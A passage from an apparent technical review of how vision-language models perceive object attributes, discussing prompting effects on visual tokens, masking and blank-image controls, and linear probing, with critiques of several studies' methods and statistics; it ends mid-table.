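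The two groups of expressions also differ in other ways, so comparing them is not the same as removing a word. The generator never uses ordinality and visibility together to describe a set of objects. A simple expression with a visibility word therefore never contains ordinality, the hardest kind of attribute, and would look easier even for a model that ignored visibility. The results for colour and shape may have a similar problem, since an expression that omits them has to rely on something else.

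The next comparison comes closer to testing whether the model reads attributes from the image. In an expression such as "the large blocks that have the same color as the metal sphere", the model has to get the colour from the sphere because the words don't name it.

| Model | Direct description | Two spatial relations | Same attribute as another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLR (accuracy) | 0.627 | 0.570 | 0.444 |
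| MAttNet (accuracy) | 0.566 | 0.634 | 0.454 |
| RMI (intersection over union) | 0.822 | 0.736 | 0.251 |
| IEP-Ref (intersection over union) | 0.928 | 0.908 | 0.647 |

All four models did much worse in the last column than with two spatial relations, although the expressions in both cases are about equally long and complex. IEP-Ref reached 0.647 with a frozen ResNet-101, so those features contain a good deal of the necessary information, and missing features are not a good explanation for the low scores. It breaks an expression into steps and uses a small network for each, which probably makes the comparison between objects easier to learn.

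False expressions also test meaning. If a scene contains no red sphere, a model that follows "the red sphere" should mark nothing. IEP-Ref was trained only on expressions that described at least one object, then tested on 10,000 that described none. It marked no pixels in more than a quarter of these cases and at most eight pixels in more than a third, but more often than not it marked something.

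Grounding models that must return a box can't respond correctly when a phrase matches nothing in the image. Lombardo and colleagues replaced either the noun in a phrase or all the other words, and found that the predicted box matched an accepted box better when the noun was kept. They suggest that the models rely mainly on the noun and less on the other words.

Their scoring exaggerates the contrast. When the noun was changed, only the original target's box counted as a match, but when the other words were changed, a box around any object of the same category counted. If a model switched from one man to another because "in a red shirt" had become "holding a racket", the switch would be scored as ignoring the new words. In a sample of 1,200 phrases with new context, 238 (about 20%) still fitted something in the picture. And since the replaced words included positions and relations as well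 as attributes, the result provides little evidence about colour or size in particular.

### Prompts that change the visual features

In the cases so far, the words could affect a model's answer without affecting its image features, but in many vision-language models they can change the features too. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors called image tokens, each covering a small patch, and the language model processes them together with the words. If the words come before the image, they can change the image tokens as these pass through the language model's layers.

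Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, measured this in two models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. Most of their images contained two or three objects in six possible colours and six shapes, and no two objects in an image shared either. Each object covered a block of 4 × 4 image tokens. The measurement for an attribute such as "red" took three steps:

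1. Run the model on 1,000 images without any text, and average the tokens of all red objects.
2. Subtract the average over all objects, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction that stands for "red".
3. Run the model on other images with a prompt, and take the dot product of each object's tokens with that direction. A larger product means that the tokens represent "red" more strongly.

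Suppose a token had only two numbers. If red objects average (5, 2) and all objects average (2, −2), the difference is (3, 4) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). A red heart whose token is (4, 3) under one prompt and (5, 3) under another has dot products of 4.8 and 5.4, so the second prompt has strengthened "red" by 0.6. Dot products from real tokens have no natural unit, so the evidence comes from comparing them across attributes and prompts.

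Song and colleagues averaged the products over 5,000 images. Compared with a prompt that only listed the objects, "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" strengthened the objects' true shapes, and the corresponding prompt about colour strengthened their true colours. Each prompt had little effect on the other attribute. In a separate analysis, they compared how similar the objects' tokens were in 36 images, one for each combination of colour and shape. Shape explained the similarities better than colour under both prompts, but the gap was smaller under the colour prompt.

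Selecting an object had a similar effect, even when the prompt didn't ask about any attribute. In some images, one object partly covered another. Prompts about the shape in front strengthened the front object's colour and shape, and prompts about the shape behind strengthened those of the back object. Asking what was to the left or right of a blue square also strengthened the attributes of the object there, mainly in the later layers. Colours and shapes that did not occur in the image, measured as a control, changed much less.

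They describe some of the small changes in the absent attributes as active suppression. For instance, asking about shape lowered the products for absent shapes. But the way the directions are built may explain this without a separate mechanism. If all six shapes are equally common, the six differences from the overall average add up to zero, so moving a token towards "square" moves it away from the other five shapes on average.

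A cue that selects an object also changes that object's tokens in a way that isn't tied to its attributes. Song and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,000 images per task to predict whether an object was the one the question was about. Probe accuracy rose from near 50% in early layers to a peak in the middle or late ones. It stayed at chance when the prompt was empty, described all the objects, or described objects that weren't there. This is expected, because without the question nothing determines which object is the target, but it rules out the possibility that the probes relied on clues in the scenes.

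To test whether the model uses this mark, the researchers extracted it as a vector and added it to an object's tokens or subtracted it from them. In a picture with one green shape, adding the vector to a blue cross could make the model count two green shapes. They used 1,000 examples per task, all of which the model had first answered correctly. The interventions changed the answer in about 60% of the counting examples and nearly all of the examples in the other tasks. Random vectors of the same length were less effective. Vectors from rendered scenes also worked on photographs.

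The evidence that the strengthened attributes matter is less direct. When Song and colleagues froze the target's tokens from some layer onward, the model's preference for the correct colour or shape over the other object's weakened, even when freezing began in the last layers. But freezing stops every later change to those tokens, including changes unrelated to colour and shape. In another test, adding an attribute's direction to the tokens at the target's position changed the model's preference much more than adding it at the other object's position. The model can therefore use the direction, but the test doesn't measure how much the smaller shifts from ordinary prompts contribute.

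### Naming the relevant attributes

A prompt can help with attributes without giving their values. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tested whether models do better when a prompt tells them which kinds of attribute to consider. The title refers to a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which somebody says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and the word could mean the rabbit, a part of it or something else about the scene.

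In Ogata and colleagues' rendered version, a model is given one positive example of an unknown concept and up to five negative ones, and has to judge whether a new image fits the concept. Each picture shows an animal with one of eight body shapes, one of five skin textures and one of five patterns. An image generator produced 1,600 pictures, and people checked them for the intended attributes and kept 1,103. The researchers used these to build 1,809 tasks, each with two positive and six negative test images. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images, so guessing gives 50%.

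The bare prompt only labels the examples as positive or negative. The "rule" prompt adds that one hidden rule explains the labels. The full prompt also names shape, texture and pattern, and states that exactly one of them matters. With the full prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra's score rose from 71.4% to 88.6% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 74.8% to 90.4%.

The full prompt also removes an ambiguity, so this result does not by itself show that the models had overlooked the relevant attributes. Suppose the positive example is a plain, woolly horse and the negative one is a plain, woolly dog. The rule could be "horse", but "woolly horse", "plain horse" and "plain, woolly horse" also fit. A test image of a horse with snake scales and tiger stripes is positive under the first rule and negative under the other three. All the positive test images are like this, sharing only the decisive attribute with the positive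 example. A model that perceived everything perfectly but adopted one of the stricter rules would therefore reject every test image and score 50%.

Ogata and colleagues therefore separated the two pieces of information for six openly available models, using all 1,809 tasks. One extra prompt adds only the hint that a single property matters. Another names the three kinds of attribute but allows combinations. The three larger models scored as follows, with 95% intervals of at most 1.1 points either way:

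| Prompt | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemma 4 31B | InternVL3.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 55.1% | 60.5% | 58.4% |
| Rule | 59.0% | 63.1% | 60.7% |
| Rule and single-property hint | 61.9% | 59.3% | 61.5% |
| Rule and names of the attributes | 62.8% | 65.6% | 60.1% |
| Rule, hint and names | 65.9% | 67.1% | 61.7% |

The hint and the names each raised Qwen's score by 3 or 4 points, and together they raised it by almost exactly the sum. The names also raised Gemma's score, but the hint alone lowered it. InternVL gained little from either. Three smaller models stayed between 50% and 59% with all of these prompts. Naming the attributes therefore helps some models, but by about 3 or 4 points when combinations remain possible. Ogata and colleagues didn't run the extra prompts on GPT and Gemini, so it is unknown how much of those models' gains of 17 and 16 points came from removing the ambiguity.

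Even a real gain from the names wouldn't show that the visual features lacked these attributes. In another condition, the experimenters supplied no attribute names. The models had to list up to four ways the examples differed, propose rules, check each rule against the examples and apply the best one. Qwen reached 69.3% and InternVL 66.0%, both better than with the full prompt, while Gemma's 65.8% was slightly worse. The models could evidently find many of the relevant attributes themselves when the procedure required it, although checking the rules may account for part of the improvement.

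### Replacing the images with attribute words

Ogata and colleagues also replaced the images with text, such as "shape: horse, texture: sheep wool, pattern: plain". In one condition, the text contained the values the model had selected from lists of possible values when shown one image at a time. In another, it contained the true attributes. All conditions used the full prompt.

| Input | Qwen3-VL-32B | Gemma 4 31B | InternVL3.5-38B | Gemma 4 12B |
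|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 65.9% | 67.1% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| The model's own readings | 71.4% | 71.9% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| True attributes | 77.7% | 84.9% | 95.9% | 55.3% |

When the experimenters also gave the correct rule, all four models scored 100%. Gemma 4 12B could therefore apply a rule to a list of attributes but couldn't work one out. It did worse with true attributes than with images even though it had misread 30% of the textures and 27% of the patterns, so that negative gain doesn't show that its vision was excellent.

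InternVL gained 34 points from true attributes, and poor perception seems to explain part of that gain. It read only 63% of the textures correctly, and replacing its readings with the true attributes added 28 points. But InternVL also failed to use attributes when it had to compare several images, even though it could name them when asked about one image at a time. Ogata and colleagues scored the full prompt on the 679 test images for which it had read every attribute in the task correctly, including those of the examples. Working from the images, it scored only 61.7%. With its readings as text, the input for these cases would have been identical to the true attributes, so it would probably have scored near 96%.

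### When the words change what the test measures

Together, the two 2026 studies suggest that a gain from naming attributes in the prompt could come partly from better visual features. In the tasks by Ogata and colleagues, the instructions come before the images, so naming texture and pattern may have strengthened those attributes in the image tokens. Ogata and colleagues didn't measure the tokens, but Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, which they tested, belong to the same families as the models in which Song and colleagues found such changes. The recognition task also names the attributes and lists their values, so a correct answer there doesn't show that the attribute was equally easy to read under the bare prompt.

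If a model reads "the purple cylinder" and a probe then finds "purple" in the cylinder's tokens, that information may have come from the word, in which case the test helped create the representation it was meant to detect.

This problem is more serious when the prompt names the colour. "Focus on the color" doesn't name one, so when it strengthens red in a red heart and blue in a blue star, the colours must come from the image. The directions for red and blue also come from runs without text, so the model represented these colours to some extent without a prompt. For prompts that do name the colour, swapping the word would be a useful control. If the prompt calls the red heart blue and the probe then reports blue, the probe has picked up the colour from the text.

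A simpler solution is to measure the features before any text enters. In the two models that Song and colleagues studied, the vision encoder finishes before the language model combines the image with the words, so no prompt can affect the encoder's output. To measure features within the language model, the experimenter can leave the text out, or put the image first if the model processes its input strictly in order. The pointing experiments by Künkele and Dobnik avoid the problem because the phrase never reaches their frozen encoder. This isn't possible with every design. SwimVG, one of the grounding models that Lombardo and colleagues tested, feeds the words into the vision encoder, so its usual image features depend on the phrase.

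Even when no text is supplied, the score depends on how the features are compared. Ogata and colleagues ran three frozen vision encoders on their tasks without a prompt, and classified a test image as positive if its features were more similar to the positive example than to the negative ones on average. The encoders scored between 70% and 75% when shape was the decisive attribute, between 53% and 60% for texture, and about 54% for pattern. The features may still encode texture and pattern despite these low scores, because the similarity measure combines everything the features contain, and a difference in body shape can easily outweigh a difference in stripes. A probe trained to recognise patterns could learn to ignore shape.

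## Masks that mark the target, hide it or remove the image

A mask can single out an object without naming its attributes, so it avoids the risk that a word in the prompt creates the information a probe later finds. But researchers use "masking" to mean marking the target, covering it, or replacing the whole image with a blank one, and these operations test different things.

If a photograph shows a blue mug beside a keyboard and a white mug beside a lamp, even a model with perfect vision can't tell which one the question "What colour is the mug?" refers to. A marking mask, such as an outline around the blue mug, shows the model which one is meant. As with any cue that selects a target, the evidence about the model's features comes from how well it answers once it has the mark.

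A hiding mask covers the blue mug and leaves the rest of the desk visible. A model may still predict that the covered object is a mug, and that it is white, because there is a white mug elsewhere on the desk. Any correct answer has to come from the context, so the score estimates how often the model could be right about the intact photograph without using the target's pixels.

A blank image, usually plain grey or black, removes the desk as well. If the model still prefers "yes" when asked "Is the mug white?", that preference, which researchers call the language prior, comes from the wording of the question and what the model learned about mugs in training.

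### Marking the target

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Referring Multiple Regions with Large Multimodal Models via Contextual Latent Steering*, tested two vision-language models on photographs with and without marks. The marks came from a method called Set-of-Mark, which draws numbered markers on the image so that a question can refer to a region by its number. These are the scores on the multiple-choice questions about attributes:

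| Attribute (number of questions) | InternVL-3.5 8B, unmarked | InternVL-3.5 8B, marked | Qwen3-VL 8B, unmarked | Qwen3-VL 8B, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (69) | 24.6% | 43.5% | 31.9% | 63.7% |
| Shape (64) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 43.7% | 64.0% |
| Texture (29) | 48.3% | 51.7% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| Material (36) | 30.6% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 63.8% |

Qwen's correct answers about colour rose from 22 to 44. The marks don't name colours, so Qwen must have read many of the colours from the image once it was given a location. InternVL gained less, with only one more correct answer on texture and none on shape. It may have had trouble following the numbered marks or seeing shapes, but the scores don't show which.

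Even with the target marked, Qwen's scores probably understate how well it recognizes attributes in ordinary photographs. *Grasp Any Region* (2025), which introduced this benchmark, GAR-Bench, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the attributes of each masked object, experts checked the lists, and a final filter kept the questions difficult for advanced models. The marked regions are also small, covering 4.4% of the image on average.

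Marks can interfere with the attributes being tested. A red outline around the blue mug puts red pixels next to it, and *RESAnything* (2025) reports that an overlay's colour can change how a model perceives a region's attributes. The paper's final method gives the model two images: a crop cut out along the mask, to show the attributes in detail, and the full image with a box around the target, to show its location. With the crop alone, the model usually failed to work out what the object was doing or how it related to its surroundings.

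*Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) points out that cropping also blurs small targets, because CLIP takes images of a fixed size and a small crop has to be enlarged. Its method keeps the whole image and averages CLIP's features over three versions of it, one with a red circle around the target, one with grey surroundings and one with blurred surroundings.

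*Alpha-CLIP* (2023) gives CLIP the mask as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, which leaves the image's pixels unchanged. But the encoder has to learn what the channel means from millions of image–text pairs with masks, so an experimenter who wants to know what the original CLIP encodes would be testing a different encoder.

The marker's design can also affect accuracy. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested 16 alternatives to a small red circle on nine models, and accuracy on the same questions shifted by as much as 21%. On a depth task, Llama 4 Scout scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash when the marker was red and lower when it was blue. Their tasks concern depth and matching points rather than attributes, but there is even more reason to vary the marker when testing colour. If a model's wrong answers change to match the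 marker's colour, the marker is influencing them.

A mark doesn't guarantee that a model will assign attributes to the right region either. PerceptionDLM, a model that describes several masked regions at once, sometimes gives one region an attribute that belongs to another. *PerceptionDLM* (2026) also lists cases in which the model reports an attribute that is typical of the object but absent from the picture. Marking the region more clearly would not necessarily prevent this second error.

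### Covering the target with noise

In *Resilience through Scene Context in Visual Referring Expression Generation*, Junker and Zarrieß (2024) trained networks to write referring expressions for objects in the RefCOCO photographs. They replaced 0%, 50% or 100% of the pixels in the target's box with random noise, and trained and tested a separate model at each noise level.

They built three versions of their better network, a transformer that worked from ResNet-152 features. The first received only the contents of the target's box and the box's coordinates and area. The second also received the rest of the image, with the target masked out. The third received the same box information as the first, but with a scene summary instead of the rest of the image. The summary lists the share of the surroundings covered by each of 134 categories, such as floor or sofa.

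Annotators then judged expressions for 200 objects, none of them people. This table gives the share of expressions that named a valid type of object:

| Input in addition to the target's box | No noise | 50% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 66.0% | 1.5% |
| Rest of the image | 81.5% | 70.5% | 66.0% |
| Scene summary | 89.0% | 81.0% | 68.0% |

Expressions written by people scored 91.0%. The network that could use the rest of the image still named two thirds of the objects when the target was completely covered. A second network, built from CLIP and the language model GPT-2, named only 19.5% under the same conditions, so how much a model can get from context depends on the model as well as the photographs.

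The target's pixels contribute less when the network also has the rest of the image. Uncovering the target raises the score by 82.5 points without context but by only 15.5 with it, because the surroundings mostly provide the same information.

Much of the success with covered targets seems to come from copying the category of nearby objects. Objects in these photographs often appear in groups, and the network was more likely to be right when the target's category covered more of the surroundings (a correlation of 0.32). The part of the network that writes the expression also directed 44% of its attention to objects of the target's category when the target was covered, compared with 27% when the network had trained without noise. Context helped much less on frames from first-person videos, where it raised accuracy on covered objects from 16.5% to 22.3% and lowered accuracy on visible ones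 from 60.9% to 57.0%.

The annotators judged only the type of object, so "the black dog" would have counted as correct for a white dog. The 66% is therefore not evidence that context reveals colour. Context probably reveals colour less often than type. The white mug on the desk is a good clue that the covered object is a mug, but a poor clue to its colour. Testing attributes this way would require scoring the colour words separately.

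An earlier experiment with a similar network gives some idea of when the target's pixels matter. *Keeping an Eye on Context* (Schüz and Zarrieß, 2023) measured the network's attention instead of covering parts of the image with noise. When the network wrote the main noun of an expression, such as "bike" in "bike next to man", about 75% of the attention it divided between target and context went to the target. For other nouns, like "man", the figure was about 45%. Attention weights are weaker evidence than noise tests, because a network can attend to a region without its answer depending on it.

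### Objects that don't belong in the scene

In most photographs the target object fits its scene, so a model can identify it correctly from its appearance or from what usually goes there. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, separated the two by replacing objects in photographs, for example swapping a laptop on an office desk for a large piece of ham. They used a measure of word similarity to choose replacements that were closely, moderately or hardly related to the scene. To control for the effects of editing, they also replaced some objects with new ones of the same kind.

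Six vision-language models had to name the object at a given location. Merlo and colleagues added noise to the target, to its surroundings or to the whole image, but didn't retrain the models. The table shows the accuracy of the smallest model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, with noise at full strength:

| Object | No noise | Noise on surroundings | Noise on target | Noise on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
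| Original | 83.7% | 84.7% | 22.8% | 20.0% |
| New, same kind | 85.5% | 83.6% | 22.2% | 25.3% |
| Closely related to scene | 51.8% | 49.0% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Moderately related | 38.3% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Hardly related | 37.6% | 37.7% | 0.7% | 3.0% |

Merlo and colleagues conclude that context distracts models from objects that don't fit the scene and helps them name fitting objects that are hard to see. The bottom row supports the first part of this conclusion. When noise covers an object that doesn't fit, leaving the scene visible lowers accuracy from 3.0% to 0.7%, as would happen if the model named something more suitable for the room.

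The rest of the table is less supportive. Covering the surroundings hardly changed this model's accuracy on misfit objects, so a distracting context can't explain why it scored 46 points lower on them than on the originals. The replacements may be rarer objects or worse pictures. Averaged over all six models, though, covering the surroundings did help with misfits. When noise covered an object that fit the scene, leaving the scene visible raised accuracy by 3 points for originals but lowered it by 3 points for new objects of the same kind.

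Oddly, the model still named a fifth of the original objects even with noise over the whole image. The noise was added to the pixel values instead of replacing them, so traces of the picture may have survived, and guessing common objects would sometimes work too. The column for noise on the target therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much context alone helps.

Merlo and colleagues repeated the test on VISIONS, a set of photographs in which someone had physically placed the wrong object in the room. Without noise, the model named 37.9% of fitting objects and 22.7% of misfits. With half-strength noise on the target, the visible scene seemed to help with fitting objects (7.3%, compared with 4.5% when the noise covered everything) and to hurt with misfits (0.6%, compared with 1.2%). But the published counts are all multiples of 26, and the dataset has 165 settings with two object positions each,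 so the percentages probably come from 330 photographs per condition. The differences would then be 24 correct answers compared with 15 for fitting objects, and 2 compared with 4 for misfits.

These experiments again score object names rather than attributes. An equivalent test for attributes would use a photograph of a blue banana to see whether the model outputs "blue", based on the pixels, or "yellow", based on the usual colour of bananas.

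### A grey image in place of the photograph

If a model wrongly labels a denim jacket as leather, the mistake may come from an error in processing the image or from the model's language prior. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, tried to distinguish these causes by asking the same questions about a photograph and about a plain grey image. They took the photographs from VAW, a dataset with annotated attributes, and asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is the jacket leather?" For each answer they recorded a margin, which is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" before the scores are converted to probabilities. A positive margin means the model answers "yes".

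The analysis covers 3,597 questions per model for which the right answer is "no". The models wrongly answered "yes" at these rates:

| Attribute | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 33.8% | 31.6% | 47.2% |
| Material | 15.7% | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| State | 25.9% | 25.7% | 32.5% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that these errors come mostly from the visual signal rather than the language prior. Their main evidence is that the margin with the photograph has rank correlations of 0.755, 0.760 and 0.835 with false "yes" answers in the three models, compared with only 0.177, 0.066 and 0.066 for the margin with the grey image.

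The first set of correlations is empty, however, because a false "yes" is by definition a margin of zero or more with the photograph. The rank correlation between any quantity and whether it exceeds a threshold depends only on the share *p* of cases above the threshold. In a large sample without ties it is

√(3*p*(1 − *p*)).

For Qwen, the three error rates in the table average 25.5% when weighted by the number of questions, and √(3 × 0.255 × 0.745) = 0.755. The same formula gives 0.760 and 0.835 for the other two models, whose average error rates are 26.0% and 36.7%. All three results match the published correlations, so the correlations only restate the error rates. Random margins with the same share above zero would have produced the same correlations.

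The low correlations for the grey image don't have this problem, so they are fair evidence that the language prior, as measured here, poorly predicts which individual questions a model gets wrong. But the prior seems to matter for some words. The average grey-image margin had a correlation of 0.42 with the rate of false "yes" answers across 49 colour words, compared with 0.03 for material words.

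Their own correction suggests that the prior contributes more to the colour errors than they allow. It subtracts a constant multiple of the grey-image margin from the margin with the photograph. This lowered the false "yes" rate for colour by 11.6 points for Qwen, 16.2 for InternVL and 17.4 for LLaVA. If the constant is positive, the subtraction can turn a "yes" into a "no" only where the model also favoured "yes" on the grey image. So in at least a third of the false "yes" answers about colour, and about half of InternVL's, the prior favoured the same mistake. The correction raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but it also made the models miss more colours that were there, and F1 fell by 2 to 3 points.

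The same correction did not improve Qwen's or InternVL's answers about material. Some of the errors about material come from the labels. Qwen's false "yes" rate for "steel" fell from 45.5% to 4.5% when the researchers set aside the 18 of 20 false "yes" answers where the object did look metallic. The same check did not change the rates for "rubber" (44.4%) and "paper" (41.9%), so those errors look like real failures to identify the material.

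Other blank-image tests show that models can sometimes answer correctly from the question alone. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma 4 31B answered every multiple-choice question in a volume task correctly without seeing the images, because the layout of the options was fixed. On some other tasks in that benchmark, scores fell by up to 60 points without the image. A model's account of what it sees is also unreliable evidence. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) reports that a model described visual evidence for its answers when the image was completely black, although its accuracy was at chance.

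The result also depends on what replaces the image. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tested several models on possessives such as "mine" and "yours". GPT-4o scored 70.3% with no image, 63.3% with an empty one and 26.6% with an unrelated one. Ovis2-4B's scores rose across the same conditions, from 2.3% to 7.0% to 31.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that grey, black, white and noise images gave margins that correlated above 0.90, but a high correlation does not mean the answers are the same. If a black image raised every margin by the same amount relative to grey, the correlation between the two would be perfect and many answers could still change from "no" to "yes".

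### What the mask itself adds

The main objection to masking is that masked images are unlike the images a network was trained on. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) removed regions from photographs and found that a ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes. With a quarter of the image removed, the predictions had little to do with what remained. One ResNet-50 classified a flatworm photograph as a crossword puzzle after patches of the image were removed, an example that the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also uses. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches before processing it, were less affected.

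A lower score after covering the mug may come from the patch rather than the missing mug. One check is to cover an equally large area elsewhere on the desk. If that lowers the score just as much, the original drop is little evidence that the mug mattered.

The outline of a mask can also reveal the answer. If a sphere is cut out of a CLEVR image along its edge, the hole is round, so a network can answer "sphere" without seeing the object. The hole also reveals the object's size. The fill may add another clue, and *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives obelisks and sunglasses as examples of classes with a distinctive outline and a colour close to the mask's.

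*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports a large leak of this kind. In one test, the masks alone gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images. These masks marked the pixels an explanation method rated as important, so they may have revealed more about the class than an ordinary object outline would.

Retraining the network on masked images, as Junker and Zarrieß did, makes the masks familiar but produces a different network. Their 66% measures how well a network can learn to name objects from context, which a network trained on intact photographs may never have learned to do. Retraining can also make leakage worse, because it gives the network thousands of examples from which to learn what the outlines mean. Merlo and colleagues avoided both problems by testing the models without retraining them, but the unfamiliar noise confused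 the models.

Box-shaped masks hide an object's outline but still reveal its position, width and height. Junker and Zarrieß gave these measurements to all their networks, and the network that received only the measurements named just 1.5% of the objects correctly. The box therefore revealed almost nothing about the type of object. It would reveal more about size, since in CLEVR a large box usually means a large object or a close one. A box also covers anything else inside it, and shadows and reflections can remain visible outside it.

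Using several fills shows whether a result depends on one of them. But solid fills all leave the same outline, so getting the same result with grey, black and white can't rule out a leak through the shape. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* recommends fills that make the mask hard to detect in the finished image. It also explains that no fill can remove the leak entirely if the mask and the remaining pixels both depend on the class, because they then share at least that information.

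Layer masking keeps a convolutional network from processing the hidden region at each layer, instead of painting over it. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* found layer masking more robust than black or grey fills for several networks, but a network pretrained with augmented images did better with grey fill. The best method depends on the network, which makes it harder to compare two encoders fairly.

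Filling the hole with realistic content doesn't guarantee a neutral image. In Merlo and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B named generated replacements of the same kind slightly more often than the original objects. They suggest that the replacements were more typical examples, or that traces of the editing drew the model's attention to them.

Researchers can measure the leak by giving the model only the mask, as a white silhouette on a black background. The model may be able to answer "mug" from the silhouette of a mug with a handle, so its score on silhouettes alone is the right baseline for a test of shape or object type. A silhouette doesn't show that the mug is blue, so tests that hide the object are easier to interpret for colour than for shape or size, as long as the fill is a neutral colour.

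## Reading attributes from the features without supplying them

Supplying an attribute changes the model's input, and the change can add clues beyond the attribute itself, as a silhouette does. A probe leaves the input unchanged and uses only the features the model computes from it.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a frozen encoder turns the picture of an object into a vector h of 1,000 numbers. A linear probe for colour has a weight vector w(c) and a constant b(c) for each colour c. It computes one score per colour,

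s(c) = w(c) · h + b(c),

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

p(c) = e^s(c) / (the sum of e^s(k) over all colours k).

With CLEVR's eight colours, the probe has 8 × 1,001 = 8,008 numbers to learn. Training and testing it takes four steps:

1. Run the encoder on labelled images and store the features.
2. Compute the probabilities for each image, and take −log p of the true colour as the loss.
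3. Adjust the weights and constants, but never the encoder, until the average loss stops falling.
4. Measure the accuracy on images that were not in the training set, ideally with new combinations of colour and shape.

An object can be both red and wooden, so for attributes that occur together researchers usually train a separate yes-or-no probe for each.

Probing estimates how much usable information the features h carry about an attribute A, written Iᵥ(h→A). The gain from a supplementary label estimates how much usable information A adds about the target Y of another task once the model has the image X, written Iᵥ(A→Y|X). A label can therefore raise the task score even when a probe already predicts the attribute well.

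The two methods should agree more closely with selecting cues, which help only if the features distinguish the target. A pointing network can still fail where a probe succeeds, because a probe learns one attribute from direct labels, while a pointing network has to learn words, colours and locations together.

### Early comparisons

A model can get better at a task without object attributes becoming easier to read from its states, as Suglia and colleagues found with their guessing game. One of the players they tested picked the right object in 41.5% of games after supervised training and in 53.5% after reinforcement learning. But the probes' F1 for attributes specific to the picture, such as colour and size, was 39.1 for the first version and 38.9 for the second. Two versions of a stronger player scored 49.1% and 59.8% in the game, and both had an F1 of 47.6. The probes read the models' states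 after dialogues between people, so they couldn't detect any improvement in the questions a model asks when it plays.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Localization vs. Semantics*, probed vision encoders. They averaged each encoder's features inside an object's box and trained linear classifiers to predict the object's name and which of 620 attributes it had. For object detection, they trained a larger network on the same frozen features. They scored attribute prediction and detection by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100.

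| Encoder | Training data | Attributes | Object names | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFA | 20 million image–text pairs | 61.7 | 57.1% | 25.0 |
| FLAVA | 70 million image–text pairs | 61.5 | 54.3% | 21.1 |
| CLIP | 400 million image–text pairs | 61.2 | 51.5% | 19.6 |
| MAE | ImageNet-1K, no text | 52.6 | 49.5% | 25.3 |
| MOCOv3 | ImageNet-1K, no text | 54.4 | 47.8% | 20.3 |

The encoders trained with language were 7 to 9 points better on attributes. However, they had also seen 15 to 300 times as many images as the 1.3 million in ImageNet-1K, so the advantage may not come from language. MAE was best at detection, so an encoder whose features reveal less about attributes may still be better at locating objects, and a pointing task requires both abilities.

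### Attributes from human norms

*Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) compared more encoders, including some trained on far more images without text. The attributes come from norms, which are lists of the properties people mention when asked about a concept. For a rose, these might include being red and smelling sweet.

Attribute lists collected from people have gaps. For example, people mentioned teeth for tigers but not for cats. Oneata and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o judge whether each of 278 attributes was a common trait of each of 1,854 concepts. They compared its answers with the human lists for ten attributes, and it recovered 94% to 100% of the entries. This check would reveal missing attributes but not wrongly added ones, and the number of concepts that "taste good" rose from 28 to 335 with GPT-4o's labels.

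They averaged an encoder's features over all the photographs of a concept, so each concept had one vector, and trained a linear probe for each attribute. The test concepts were always new to the probe. From the F1 they subtracted what guessing at the attribute's frequency would achieve, which is about 11 points on average. (A control task with random labels should give roughly the same baseline here, because random labels can't carry over to new concepts.)

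| Encoder | Learned from | F1 above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, untrained | Nothing | 15.4 |
| Max ViT | 1.3 million images with category labels | 29.0 |
| ViT-MAE | 1.3 million images | 35.6 |
| Max ViT | 14 million images with category labels | 43.3 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 44.5 |
| Swin-V2 | 14 million images, possibly with labels | 47.0 |
| CLIP, image encoder | 400 million image–text pairs | 48.4 |
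| SigLIP | 4 billion image–text pairs | 50.1 |
| Gemma, a language model | Text only | 49.8 |

CLIP beats DINOv2 by only 4 points, so much of the advantage that Li and colleagues found may have come from the amount of data.

The effect of category labels is less clear. Oneata and colleagues describe Swin-V2 as trained without labels and suggest that labels do harm, since Max ViT, which was trained with them, scored lower. But the Swin-V2 checkpoint they list appears to have been trained as a classifier on labelled images. If so, the best encoder trained on images alone is DINOv2, which barely beats the larger Max ViT despite training on ten times as many images. On the smaller dataset, ViT-MAE, trained without labels, still beats Max ViT, although the two networks also differ in design.

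Among the types of attribute, the probes did best on taxonomy ("is a mammal"), motion and taste. Image encoders generally beat older word embeddings and, to some extent, the newer language models. This was true of colour but also, surprisingly, of functions and encyclopaedic facts. Scores for four single attributes show how much the results vary:

| Attribute | Swin-V2 | CLIP, images | CLIP, text | Gemma |
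|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has four legs | 78.5 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
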